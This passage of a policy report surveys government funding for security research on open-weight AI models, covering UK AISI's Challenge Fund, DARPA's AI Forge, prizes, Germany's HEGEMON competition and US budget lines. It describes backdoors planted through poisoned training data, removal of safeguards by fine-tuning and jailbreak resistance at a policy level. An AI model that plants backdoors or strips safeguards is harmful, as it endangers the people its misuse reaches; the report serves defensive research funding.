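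| In-house research | Government scientists | The government | Through salaries | Urgent or hazardous tests |
| Free computing time | Usually the applicant | The funder risks the computing and the applicant risks staff time | No cash payment | Training models from scratch |

### Grants and the Challenge Fund

Grants work well when nobody knows which approach is best, because applicants propose their own. UK AISI's Challenge Fund is a typical scheme. It opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, and offered universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

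Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, human control of AI systems, alignment (making systems act as people intend) and society's resilience to AI. UK AISI counts misuse of open models as a safeguards problem, so researchers could apply to the £5 million fund to study it, but none of the money was reserved for that purpose.

UK AISI's *Grants* page and the official grant listing describe the process:

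1. Applicants sent in a statement of eligibility and a short expression of interest. UK AISI aimed to choose a shortlist within four weeks.
2. Each shortlisted team worked with a "research sponsor" from the institute to turn its idea into a full application, usually over two weeks.
3. UK AISI aimed to decide within another four weeks.
4. Successful teams signed a grant agreement and then reported regularly on their spending and results.

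The research sponsor can steer a team away from work that someone else has already done. But a sponsor who has helped to shape a proposal may find it hard to judge that proposal impartially, so other people should make the final decision. UK AISI relied more on outsiders in an earlier scheme, its Systemic Safety Grants. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before UK AISI chose 20.

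Applicants also had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This test of additionality is hard to apply because every applicant has a reason to claim that their project meets it. A funder could ask what the team would do with half the money, or which other funders had turned it down. It could also check later what happened to proposals that narrowly missed out. Suppose the fund paid for 50 projects at £100,000 each, and 20 of 50 similar proposals that it rejected went ahead anyway. The fund would then have produced about 30 extra projects, at a cost of about £167,000 each.

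Under the original terms, the fund would pay only when a project was complete, which was hard on small organisations. A team with a £200,000 project would have had to find the whole sum elsewhere first. About three months after the launch, following feedback from applicants, UK AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. If the project lasted a year, the team would have to cover about £17,000 at a time, plus any costs that arose while a payment was being processed. Each payment depends on a progress report, and the institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. It also published guidance on which costs applicants could claim and brought its list of priorities closer to its own research agenda. By the time of these changes, it had received more than a hundred applications.

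The government said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, according to its notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contract opportunities. The notice lists no awards. According to its grants page, the institute selected 20 projects under the earlier scheme, but the page lists no Challenge Fund winners. Neither source shows whether any of the £5 million went to work on open models. Funders could fix this cheaply by publishing the title, amount and purpose of every grant and recording whether the work concerns open models.

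### Contracts run by a programme manager

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, is known for giving individual managers a lot of control. A manager typically joins for a few years, sets a technical goal, pays several teams to pursue it and stops paying those that fall behind. IARPA ran TrojAI in a similar way, and NIST tested every team's backdoor detector on the same hidden models.

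Having several teams work on the same problem produces results that outsiders can compare, which separate grants rarely do. But a poor choice of problem affects every team at once, and the problem can also become outdated. TrojAI, for example, spent far more rounds on image classifiers than on large language models.

AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and NSF developed with help from CAISI, is meant to adapt faster. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges and promises to update them every six months. They draw on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Three of the challenges are especially relevant to open models:

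- building models that withstand poisoned training data and backdoors;
- recording where each part of an AI system came from and what changed between versions;
- measuring resistance to attack well enough to support decisions about using a system.

None of AI Forge's 15 challenges is specifically about people removing safeguards from a downloaded model. Supply-chain research is eligible for AI Forge funding, but researchers would have to interpret the challenges broadly to include work on tamper resistance.

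A university can submit one five-page proposal to AI Forge in each round, on a single challenge. A governing council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "pitch day", then picks the winners, and the nonprofit Riverside Research negotiates their contracts. Winners have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads but not computing. It listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

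A 12-month limit reduces the loss from a bad choice of project, but it may be too short for a project that needs to build a dataset, train a large model and then let other people attack it. The programme also excludes many of the world's experts, because project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents and foreign researchers in other roles need approval. The Challenge Fund accepted applicants from any country.

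### Prizes

Fist told Congress that federal research agencies under the House science committee had offered more than $60 million in prizes in 2024. The prizes covered many subjects, so the figure is evidence that agencies can run prizes but doesn't measure spending on AI security. Fist suggested using prizes to find ways to detect or remove backdoors, reduce misuse of open models and make them more robust. He argued that prizes attract a wide range of competitors and that the government pays only for success.

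One of his examples was the Vesuvius Challenge, in which competitors built an open AI model to read scrolls that a volcanic eruption had turned to charcoal. Judges could check an entry by looking for readable text. A defence against tampering is much harder to judge, since it may look successful only because the attackers gave up too soon.

Prizes suit attacks better than defences. A team that claims to have restored a model's missing knowledge can hand over the modified model, and judges can test it in a day. Backdoor detection also suits a prize if the organisers plant the backdoors themselves and so know the answers, but they need to define success precisely. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, accepting any prompt that produced the harmful text would have rewarded teams that hadn't found the planted trigger.

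Competitors also must pay their own costs until someone wins. A company may be able to do this, but a university group that needs a hundred processors for a month probably can't. A funder could offer small grants or free computing to promising entrants, though it would then take back some of the risk.

### Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if someone develops it to a set standard. Fist says Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that helped deliver a COVID vaccine in under a year, used this method, among others. He proposes using it for interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers and might help expose backdoors.

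Hedlin has proposed a commitment for open models themselves. The US government would set performance and safety criteria and pay American developers only when they delivered open-weight models that met them. It would take no shares in the companies. Hedlin argues that some developers struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free, and that a promise of future revenue would help. He thinks the commitment would need to be worth tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be more than 300 times what the agencies in Fist's example offered in prizes in 2024.

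The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because a vaccine maker still has to supply each dose, whereas anyone, including the government, can download a model's weights once the developer publishes them. Hedlin's commitment would therefore work more like an enormous prize for releasing a model. Most of the money would reward developers for building capable models, and it would support safeguards research only as far as the safety criteria required it.

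Those criteria would also be hard to write today. If they required a model to resist determined tampering, developers might refuse to invest because they thought nobody could meet the criteria. If they required only that the model refuse dangerous requests when released, the government could pay billions for safeguards that users can remove in minutes.

A smaller commitment could make more sense for tools the government itself needs. For example, it could promise to buy licences for a backdoor scanner that finds 95% of planted backdoors in an independent test and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models. Agencies would then get a product they could use, and the developer could also sell it to other customers.

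### Staged competitions and HEGEMON

A government can run a staged competition, in which it pays several teams to develop rival solutions and compares them as they progress. Germany's Cyberagentur, a state-owned agency that funds cybersecurity research, is using this approach in its HEGEMON programme on foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks.

Cyberagentur's *HEGEMON researches evaluation and adaptation of generative foundation models for safety-critical applications* announced the HEGEMON competition in June 2025. The agency uses pre-commercial procurement, a procedure for buying research when no finished product exists. It pays the full cost of the research, and the teams keep the right to exploit their results.

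Four teams are adapting models for work with maps and geographical information, including a chatbot that answers questions about a map. Each team also develops benchmarks for such models. The agency calls the format "everyone against everyone" because every model is evaluated on every team's benchmarks. Of the 16 pairings of a model with a team's benchmarks, 12 use a rival's, so a team gains little by writing benchmarks that favour its own model.

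The teams submit their work to a separate platform, where all the models run under the same conditions. Cyberagentur's *Europe’s path to a more transparent application of foundation models* schedules tests after nine, 20 and 36 months. According to dida's *HEGEMON*, an account by one of the contractors, the project began in November 2025, so the first test was due in mid-2026. dida's criteria include resistance to jailbreaks and to instructions hidden in documents, and the ability to run a model without foreign infrastructure.

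The HEGEMON competition funds related research, though not specifically on the security of open models. German security agencies want to know which foreign models they can rely on, and the four teams may fine-tune open ones. In its announcements, the agency running the competition gives no budget and does not mention dropping any team.

The Cyberagentur typically starts with six teams and narrows them to one, according to the Science|Business article *Inside Germany's digital sovereignty agency*. In a separate €30 million competition on cybersecurity, the agency planned to start with six teams and run four phases over five years. Two projects reached the longest phase, with up to €10 million each, so as much as two-thirds of the budget could go to teams that had already shown what they could do.

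A competition on tamper resistance could copy much of this design. Each team would build a defence and then attack the other three. But the funder would need to change the intellectual property rules, because a defence that one company owns would do much less good than one every developer can use.

### In-house research and free computing

A government can redirect its own scientists much faster than it can run a competition. UK AISI and CAISI were able to test Kimi K3 before its weights became public because they already had staff and test software. Fist proposed a similar American team to analyse foreign models and chips, and suggested placing it in NIST because NIST can hire flexibly and pay relatively well.

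In-house research also has disadvantages. The best candidates can earn far more at AI companies, and a government may be reluctant to publish evidence that its own ideas failed. The government's priorities can also change without a public decision. One UK AISI scientist worked on reducing the misuse of open-weight models before becoming acting lead of a team that tests models' alignment, according to *UKAISI Red-Team* by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. A funder that wants steady work on open models would have to assign a team to it and protect the team's budget.

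Free computing time is most useful for research on training-data filtering, because researchers have to train at least two models to measure a filter's effect. Governments can provide it through national supercomputers such as Isambard-AI or by paying cloud companies. AI Forge doesn't count computing toward its $1.5 million limit and sets no fixed maximum for it, but applicants must justify their estimates. UK AISI says it may provide computing to Challenge Fund projects case by case.

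A grant of computing time doesn't cover the salaries of the people who use it. The time also has to come in a suitable form. A team training a large model needs many processors at once, so a few hours a week over several years would be almost useless. Credits for using a closed model through its developer's service would not help researchers who work on tampering.

### What £5 million could buy

The Challenge Fund's £5 million could pay for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. Even the smallest grant could support useful attacks on existing defences, since some attacks on filtered models cost less than $100 in computing, and most of the money would pay for people's time.

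Training a model from scratch costs more. The *Deep Ignorance* project trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

*6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations*

One training run would take about 16,000 hours on a modern AI processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the run would cost $40,000, or about £31,000 at $1.30 to the pound. A £200,000 grant could pay for training a filtered model and an unfiltered one, and leave about £138,000 for staff, data and testing.

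The same comparison on a much larger model could use up the entire fund. Fist notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, or about £4.3 million, so two versions would have cost about £8.6 million. Fist also cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. If that held for two years after V3's release in December 2024, two models of similar ability would cost about £540,000 to train. The fund could afford that, but V3 is no longer close to the best open models, and results might not carry over to larger ones.

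The fund could instead offer a single £5 million prize and keep the money if nobody won. This may attract less than £5 million of research. Suppose ten equally good teams consider entering, and there is a one-in-four chance that one of them will win. Each team then has a 2.5% chance of winning, worth £125,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that, and the ten together have none to spend more than £1.25 million. Some might spend more for the prestige or because they could sell the result, but a team that needed £1 million of computing would probably stay away.

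A mixture of these choices would probably produce more than any one of them. A funder with £5 million could spend £2 million on 20 small grants, £1.5 million on training mid-sized models with the most promising defences, £1 million on prizes for people who break those defences, and £500,000 on independent tests. It would have to spend the money in stages, because it needs the early results to choose which defences to scale up.

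### Writing a testable goal for tamper resistance

"Make open models safer" is too vague to be a goal, and "survive 10,000 steps of fine-tuning" says little about security because extra steps are so cheap. A useful goal would describe the attacker's resources, the harm to prevent and the abilities that the model must keep. Here is an invented example:

*No attack costing less than $100,000, including the cost of data, may raise an open model's score above 30% on a private test of 400 four-choice questions about dangerous biology. The model must have at least 30 billion parameters and, before any attack, score within two percentage points of an unprotected version on general tests.*

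The attacker's budget should include data because good data can cost far more than computing. A funder should set the budget in dollars rather than as a multiple of the cost of attacking an unprotected model. If that cost is $50, a 20-fold increase raises it only to $1,000. A $100,000 target may be far beyond today's methods, so a funder could also set easier targets of $1,000 and $10,000 and pay more for each higher level.

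The pass mark needs some statistics. A model that knows nothing about the subject will get about 25% of four-choice questions right by guessing. On a test of *n* questions, the typical random variation in its score is:

*standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)*

With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, and about one in ten models that only guess would score above 30%. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, and only about one in a hundred would. But attackers will make many attempts and report the best. If 40 separate attacks each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be one in three. The testers should therefore retest the most successful attack with new questions before declaring the defence broken.

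The rules must also cover attacks that ruin the model. A funder could adopt the *TamperBench* rule and count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its general ability. The funder must then decide whether attackers may give the model scientific papers or web access. Filtered models can use hazardous information that someone supplies, so it would make sense to report scores with and without this help.

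To test a defence, a funder could give several independent teams the model's weights and a full description of the method, then pay a bonus to any team that breaks it. DARPA's challenge on measuring robustness calls for repeatable tests and for measures of how systems perform when attackers adapt. To encourage lasting defences, a funder could hold back half of a prize until the method has survived a year of public attacks.

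Even a careful test covers only the attacks and subjects its designers thought of. The Cyberagentur acknowledges this limit of its own competition in *Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in a Security Context (HEGEMON)* (2025), warning that researchers may find no adequate way to evaluate some AI systems because every benchmark is specific and finite. A model that met the invented goal would be harder to misuse for biology, but a hacker could still use it to do harm.

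### Handling results that would help attackers

Research on safeguards can produce better attacks, collections of hazardous documents and models with their safeguards removed. Publishing everything would help criminals, but keeping everything secret would stop developers from learning which defences fail.

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish the details after a fix is available. This works less well for open models because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication can still be worthwhile if it gives the developer time to improve the next model or other people time to protect themselves. Fist proposes that American AI companies warn the government and operators of critical infrastructure about new hacking abilities in their models, giving them time to find and repair vulnerable software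 before those abilities spread. A public funder could require its researchers to give the same kind of warning.

A sensible publication rule would treat the products of a project differently:

- Researchers would publish each defence, whether it failed and roughly how much the successful attack cost.
- They would first share new attack code with developers and approved testers, and publish it later if the benefit to defenders outweighed the help to criminals.
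- They would not publish hazardous datasets or models that they had made more dangerous.

The restriction on data is probably the most important. Fine-tuning software is already public, so withholding another version achieves little, but a well-organised collection of hazardous documents could save an attacker months of work. The restriction does not help where the data are already public, as most of the viral protein sequences in Maiwald and colleagues' study were.

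Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using harmless substitutes. Glarou and Jaggi used ordinary medical knowledge in place of a dangerous subject, so other researchers could repeat the whole experiment safely. A funder could require a substitute for early research and allow hazardous material only when a method was promising enough to need a realistic test.

AI Forge's rules favour openness. Its projects must qualify as "fundamental research", a US government term for work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The programme also expects teams to release what they produce under licences that let anyone reuse it. These conditions would help a good defence spread, but they don't suit a project that needs to keep its attack data private. Government scientists could do the work that involves this data, or the funder could pay for it under a separate contract with stricter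 security.

Funders and researchers should agree on rules for publishing results before a project begins. Otherwise, an agency could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing failure, or a researcher could publish a dangerous result before anyone had considered the consequences. The agreement could give an independent panel 60 days to review a sensitive result and require the funder to publish at least a short account of any defence that failed.

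## Which governments have paid, and how much was for open models?

Public records in the United States and Britain show very little money given expressly for research on the security of open models. The clearest examples are three NSF awards worth at most $2.19 million in total. Much larger sums either could have funded such research or went to AI security in general. Both governments also employ staff who study open models, but the cost of that work is unclear.

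### How to count the money

Whether a payment is named, eligible or related funding depends on its purpose: research expressly on the security of open models, research that may include it, or AI security in general. A few cases need extra rules:

- A fund that has not announced its winners counts as eligible. Once the winners are known, each grant counts separately. If a £5 million fund gave £400,000 to two projects on tampering with open models, only the £400,000 would become named funding.
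- Money for building open models does not count, even if security researchers later use the models.
- An agency's whole AI budget does not count either, because most of it pays for work that has nothing to do with security.

Adding the classes together would produce a large but meaningless total, because eligible funding may lead to no work on open models and some sums would be counted twice. A contract under a joint programme also appears in the budget of the agency that paid for it.

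| Funder | Programme or project | Sum | Years | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF (US) | AIGIS, on the model supply chain | $410,000 | Recently begun | Named |
| NSF (US) | Indiana University project to protect science from the risks of open models | $1.18 million | Awarded September 2026 | Named |
| NSF (US) | System that recommends open models to scientists | Up to $600,000 | Until August 2028 | Named in part |
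| DARPA and NSF (US) | AI Forge | No published total; first-round limit of $1.5 million per project | From 2026 | Eligible |
| IARPA (US) | TrojAI, on backdoors | Not established | From 2020 | Related |
| CAISI (US) | Staff assessments of open models | Not established | From 2025 | Named in effect |
| UK AISI | Challenge Fund | £5 million | Opened 2025 | Eligible |
| UK AISI | Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | One-year projects | Related |
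| UK AISI | Staff research and tests on open models | Not established | Continuing | Named in effect |
| Cyberagentur (Germany) | HEGEMON | No budget in its announcements | 2025 to 2028 | Related |
| European Research Council (EU) | "AGI-Safety" grant | Not established | Not established | Eligible |

The first two NSF awards total $1.59 million, and the third adds between $0 and $600,000, depending on how much of it goes to security. This total is a minimum, because other named grants may exist.

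All three NSF awards mainly fund work on protecting people who download a model. None funds work on preventing people from removing a model's safeguards and using it against others, although the economic case for public money is strongest there. Research on tampering has instead relied on UK AISI's staff, donated computing and general grants such as the European one. NSF mostly funds projects that academics propose, so its three awards probably reflect the interests of a few university teams more than any federal decision to study open models.

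Fist asked Congress to extend NSF's open-source security programme to AI, which implies that the programme did not yet cover AI models well. An award from the programme should count as related funding unless its description mentions AI models.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of recommended actions for federal agencies. One section is about encouraging open models. The stated reasons are the familiar ones of privacy, academic research and independence from a single supplier. The administration left the decision to release a model to its developer, and recommended five actions:

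- improve the financial market for computing, so that academics and start-ups need not sign long contracts with cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme led by NSF;
- prepare NAIRR to run permanently;
- publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal spending;
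- have NTIA bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

None of these is research on the security of open models, though a researcher could use the computing to test a safeguard. NTIA's task is a marked change from 2024, when the agency, under President Biden, recommended that the government support outside research on reducing the risks of open weights.

Security research appears in a separate section on interpretability, control and robustness (here, a system's ability to withstand attack). The administration told DARPA to lead a programme on these subjects with CAISI and NSF, and said the strategic plan should give them priority. It also wanted several agencies to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other faults. The stated reason was that officials cannot safely use a system in defence if nobody can explain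 or predict what it does. This concern applies equally to open and closed models.

Two of the tasks the plan gave CAISI mostly concern open models in practice, because the leading Chinese models are open. The first, studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions, is research on political content. The second is assessing the security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that could come from using adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors. Checking for backdoors is security research, but the administration defined the task by where a system comes from, not by whether its weights are public.

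### What agencies have done since

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits progress on the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026. The Washington think tank judged that the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public information. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document, so the count measures activity more than results.

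On computing, the Wilson Center reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. These totals do not show how many teams worked on security or on open models. The center found no sign of the new federal market for computing.

Work on the strategic plan went more slowly. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a January 2026 hearing, mentions only one step towards the strategic plan, the April 2025 request for ideas. R Street and CNAS were among those that replied. The government therefore had R Street's detailed proposal for research on the weaknesses of open models before it published the Action Plan, but it left that research out of the Action Plan's section on open models.

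Building open models has attracted far more money than studying their security. According to the House Science Committee, NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, to create open models for science. NSF's share is more than 30 times the combined maximum value of its three security awards. As a by-product, the project may help security researchers, who need fully open models to study how training data affects behaviour.

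DARPA's programme became AI Forge, which opened in June 2026. DARPA says it funds this work because the problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them. This is close to the public-good argument, applied to national security. The original challenges on poisoned training data and provenance are the most useful to researchers who work on open models.

DARPA thinks that nobody can guarantee the integrity of data collected from the internet, and that a small, fixed number of altered files may be enough to plant a backdoor. It therefore wants training methods that limit the influence of suspect data, and tests that reveal the effects of a backdoor even when researchers cannot find the poisoned files.

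To establish provenance, DARPA wants signatures, secure registries and reproducible training runs. It also suggests "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions of a model to find what changed. Someone who downloads a modified copy of an open model could test it against the original this way, whereas with a closed model, only the developer is sure to have both versions.

Other parts of AI Forge suit closed models better. One challenge is to explain long chains of errors without access to a model's internal workings, and the programme offers universities access to leading AI companies' models. DARPA hopes those companies will later invest in the same research. Researchers can therefore use AI Forge money to work on open models, but the challenges don't direct them to do so.

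The connection may be getting weaker. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges and adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which includes deciding whether to keep trusting a system as conditions change. None of the nine titles mentions training data, backdoors or provenance. Researchers could probably fit work on backdoors under "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption", but they would have to argue that it belongs there.

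The programme's total cost is also unclear. In June, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, but the official first-round limit of $1.5 million is the better guide. Ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million, excluding computing.

### How much the US spends on AI research

The best official overview of federal spending is the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy. The Council puts the request for AI research in the 2026 financial year at just over $2.8 billion, with $1,834.0 million in a dedicated AI category and $988.8 million for AI work in other categories, such as robotics and data management.

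| AI research, $ million | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI category, all agencies | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work in other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Part of that work in cybersecurity and privacy | 151.1 | 199.9 | 65.6 |
| NSF, dedicated AI category | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| DARPA, dedicated AI category | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
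| NIST, dedicated AI category | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |

The combined request for 2026 is about a third lower than the estimate for 2025, but the real fall may be smaller. The Council says that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas, and that its figures for 2026 may differ from final spending. Congress decides how much agencies get. The earlier years also include some one-off money, such as $100 million for military AI research in 2025.

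Security and resilience is one of six areas of work within the dedicated category, and the Council does not divide the money among them, so there is no separate funding line for AI security, let alone for open models. The security area covers research on making systems easier to interpret and control, countering AI-driven attacks, and reducing vulnerabilities such as "model manipulation". Open-weight models appear under a different area, which is about giving researchers and companies better resources. There, the Council includes them with datasets and software as resources for agencies to make more widely available.

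The cybersecurity and privacy row is the closest match to this subject, but a poor one. It may include projects that use AI to defend ordinary networks, and it leaves out security research in the dedicated category. Even so, the drop from $199.9 million to $65.6 million is large. NSF's share of the row falls from $44.0 million to $9.7 million. NSF made all three awards with named funding, so cuts there could affect research on open models more than cuts at an agency that has never funded it.

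The three awards, spread over several years, have a maximum combined value of less than a tenth of one per cent of the AI request for 2026 alone. The government's total spending on open-model security may be higher, because some of the $2.8 billion may pay for such work under another description.

### CAISI's work and its budget

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 by restructuring and renaming the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some have yet to do so, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone searching for federal grants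 or budgets has to try both the old and new terms.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists checking adversaries' systems for backdoors as one of the centre's duties. The centre has kept testing Chinese open models, most recently GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

This work is in effect named funding, because the government pays people to study particular open models. Agencies and companies get an assessment of how capable or vulnerable one model is, which the next release may make obsolete within months. Unlike a research grant, the work does not produce new ways to resist tampering or find backdoors, though the tests may help others develop them. The Wilson Center notes that the public record does not yet show how agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

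NIST requested $47.8 million for its dedicated AI category in 2026. CAISI is part of NIST, so if all of CAISI's research money comes from this category, that money can't be much more than $47.8 million. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a machine-written wiki page, gives $10 million as the starting budget of CAISI's predecessor. That figure still needs checking, and it is a poor guide to the centre's current cost because the centre has since changed its name twice and taken on more duties.

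The centre's place in government may also be changing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. If the move goes ahead, NIST's budget may no longer show the full cost of the work.

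### A security strategy that omits open weights

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) sets out where federal research should support national security. An appendix lists 14 critical technologies, with examples of each. The 12 examples for AI include foundation models, interpretability and control, and "adversarial robustness and AI security", but none is about open weights.

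Patrick Tucker, writing for Nextgov, a news site about federal technology, called the omission of open-weight AI from the strategy's list a huge oversight, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. He argued that the strategy favoured a few well-connected companies over cheaper alternatives. The Action Plan had given open models their own section a year earlier, and the new list was detailed enough to mention brain-computer interfaces and digital assets.

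The omission is weak evidence of a decision against open models. The White House says that the examples illustrate each field and "are not meant to be comprehensive". It also promises more detailed plans for individual technologies, and The Next Web points out that the one for AI could still cover open weights. In any case, the strategy assigns no money.

In practice, the strategy affects how researchers and officials justify their plans. The White House tells agencies to devote part of their research to the technologies it lists. A scientist who wants to study backdoors in open models can cite the entry on AI security, or "computing supply chain security", which is listed under a different technology. Such research is eligible for funding, but the strategy contains nothing an official could cite to reserve money for open models.

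In the strategy, the White House sets out a general principle that the government should pay more of the cost of critical security needs where private investors have less incentive to do so. Research on tamper resistance fits that description well.

### What Britain has funded

UK AISI treats misuse of open models as a research objective, and the US Action Plan contains nothing comparable. Britain has two main grant schemes for outside researchers. The £5 million Challenge Fund allowed projects on this misuse but has no published list of winners. The earlier scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, has a published list, but no award on it is clearly for this research.

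The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* names 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each, so the grants total at most £4 million. The institute announced the programme at an international AI summit in Seoul. Two bodies within UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, led the assessment of applications. The grants were for about a year of research into protecting the systems where people are putting AI, such as hospitals, financial markets and transport.

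None of the 20 titles mentions open models, tampering, backdoors or the filtering of training data. Most projects are about what happens when organisations use AI:

- Queen Mary University of London is studying skills in the workplace.
- The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is working on AI in hazardous industries.
- The Alan Turing Institute is examining disinformation during security incidents.
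- Ulster University is looking at AI agents in judicial decisions.

A few projects come closer to open-model security. Imperial College London's project is on confidential and certified inference, which means running a model in a way that protects private data and lets others check how it ran. Oxford researchers are studying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. A project led by the University of Southampton is about models that can work out where a photograph was taken. Its results might be useful for open-model security, because a stalker could run an open model of this kind without its developer knowing. But closed models pose the same privacy risk, and the project's title covers both.

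Judging by their titles, none of the Systemic Safety Grants is expressly for open models, so the £4 million counts as related funding. Titles are only a rough guide, and some of the teams have probably used open models in their experiments because they are cheap and researchers can inspect their internals. But the count includes only research into the risks of openness, not all research that uses open models.

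UK AISI has contributed more directly through its own staff, who helped test training-data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, studied the same method in protein models, and measured the hacking ability of Chinese open models. The institute's total budget overstates its spending on this work because it also covers tests of closed models and research on many other risks.

The US government's plans hardly mention the security of open models as a separate subject, but NSF has funded academics to study it. Britain has made misuse of open models an official research problem, though government staff have done most of the identifiable work. An outside researcher seeking money specifically for this subject would therefore have found the better precedent in the United States.

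### Funding in other countries

Germany's HEGEMON competition, the European Research Council's grant, and the Canadian and German public money behind *TamperBench* all had broader purposes than the security of open models. In each case, researchers or contractors decided how much attention open models would get.

A public consortium in Switzerland released its model's training data, so outsiders can inspect the data for poisoned or hazardous material. The release is useful to security researchers, but the cost of producing the model should be counted separately from security funding.

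The table has no entries for France, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India or China, but this doesn't show that they have spent nothing. Their research agencies may describe relevant work in other languages or under headings such as trustworthy AI, so a fair comparison would require searching each agency's calls for proposals and awards. The EU's wider research programmes would need the same search, since the one grant listed here is a tiny part of them.

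China is the most important gap because its companies develop most of the leading open models. A Chinese programme that led Moonshot or Alibaba to use a better safeguard could protect more people than a larger programme elsewhere whose safeguards no major developer adopted.

### Why the totals are uncertain

The House Science Committee says that the Department of Energy funds classified AI research related to national security. Intelligence agencies' spending is also hard to trace in public accounts. The National Science and Technology Council lists IARPA among the participants in its programme, but its budget tables have no row for IARPA. IARPA's TrojAI programme therefore does not appear as a separate item in the $2.8 billion total, even though it is public and has published results. A secret programme to examine Chinese open models would be even harder to find.

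Staff time can be worth as much as a grant without appearing anywhere as research funding. In a hypothetical case, five government scientists, each costing $300,000 a year with overheads, spend three months testing one open model. Their work would cost $375,000, nearly as much as NSF's whole AIGIS award. A country that does research in-house can therefore seem to spend nothing. Spending can also be overstated if someone counts a testing institute's entire budget as money for open models.

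Free computing is also hard to count, because its value depends on the price chosen. A training run on the scale of *Deep Ignorance* takes 16,000 hours of computing, which would be worth about $40,000 at a commercial rental price of $2.50 an hour. If a national supercomputer could supply those hours for $1 each, the run would cost taxpayers only $16,000. Free computing may not be publicly funded at all, since companies supply some of what NAIRR offers.

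Finally, many project descriptions are too vague to classify. A search of award titles would miss the European grant, for example. Other projects may mention open-source software, or use an open model as a tool, without studying its security. A careful count would need each project's proposal and results as well as its title. For a broad grant, it would also need the share spent on open models, which researchers rarely have reason to record.

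## How does public money compare with private, philanthropic and academic effort?

Companies and philanthropies mostly fund AI safety in general, as governments do, and rarely set money aside for open models. The clearest exception is Thinking Machines Lab, which offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits to study the safety of open-weight models. The largest pooled fund, the £27 million Alignment Project, has more than five times the budget of UK AISI's Challenge Fund. But it pays for research on AI systems that act against people's intentions and only touches on what people do with a downloaded model.

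### What companies pay for

A company that publishes a model's weights does some of the safety research itself. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data are in effect dedicated funding, because each company assigned staff and computing to the risks of a particular open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major developers have begun to use such techniques in real releases.

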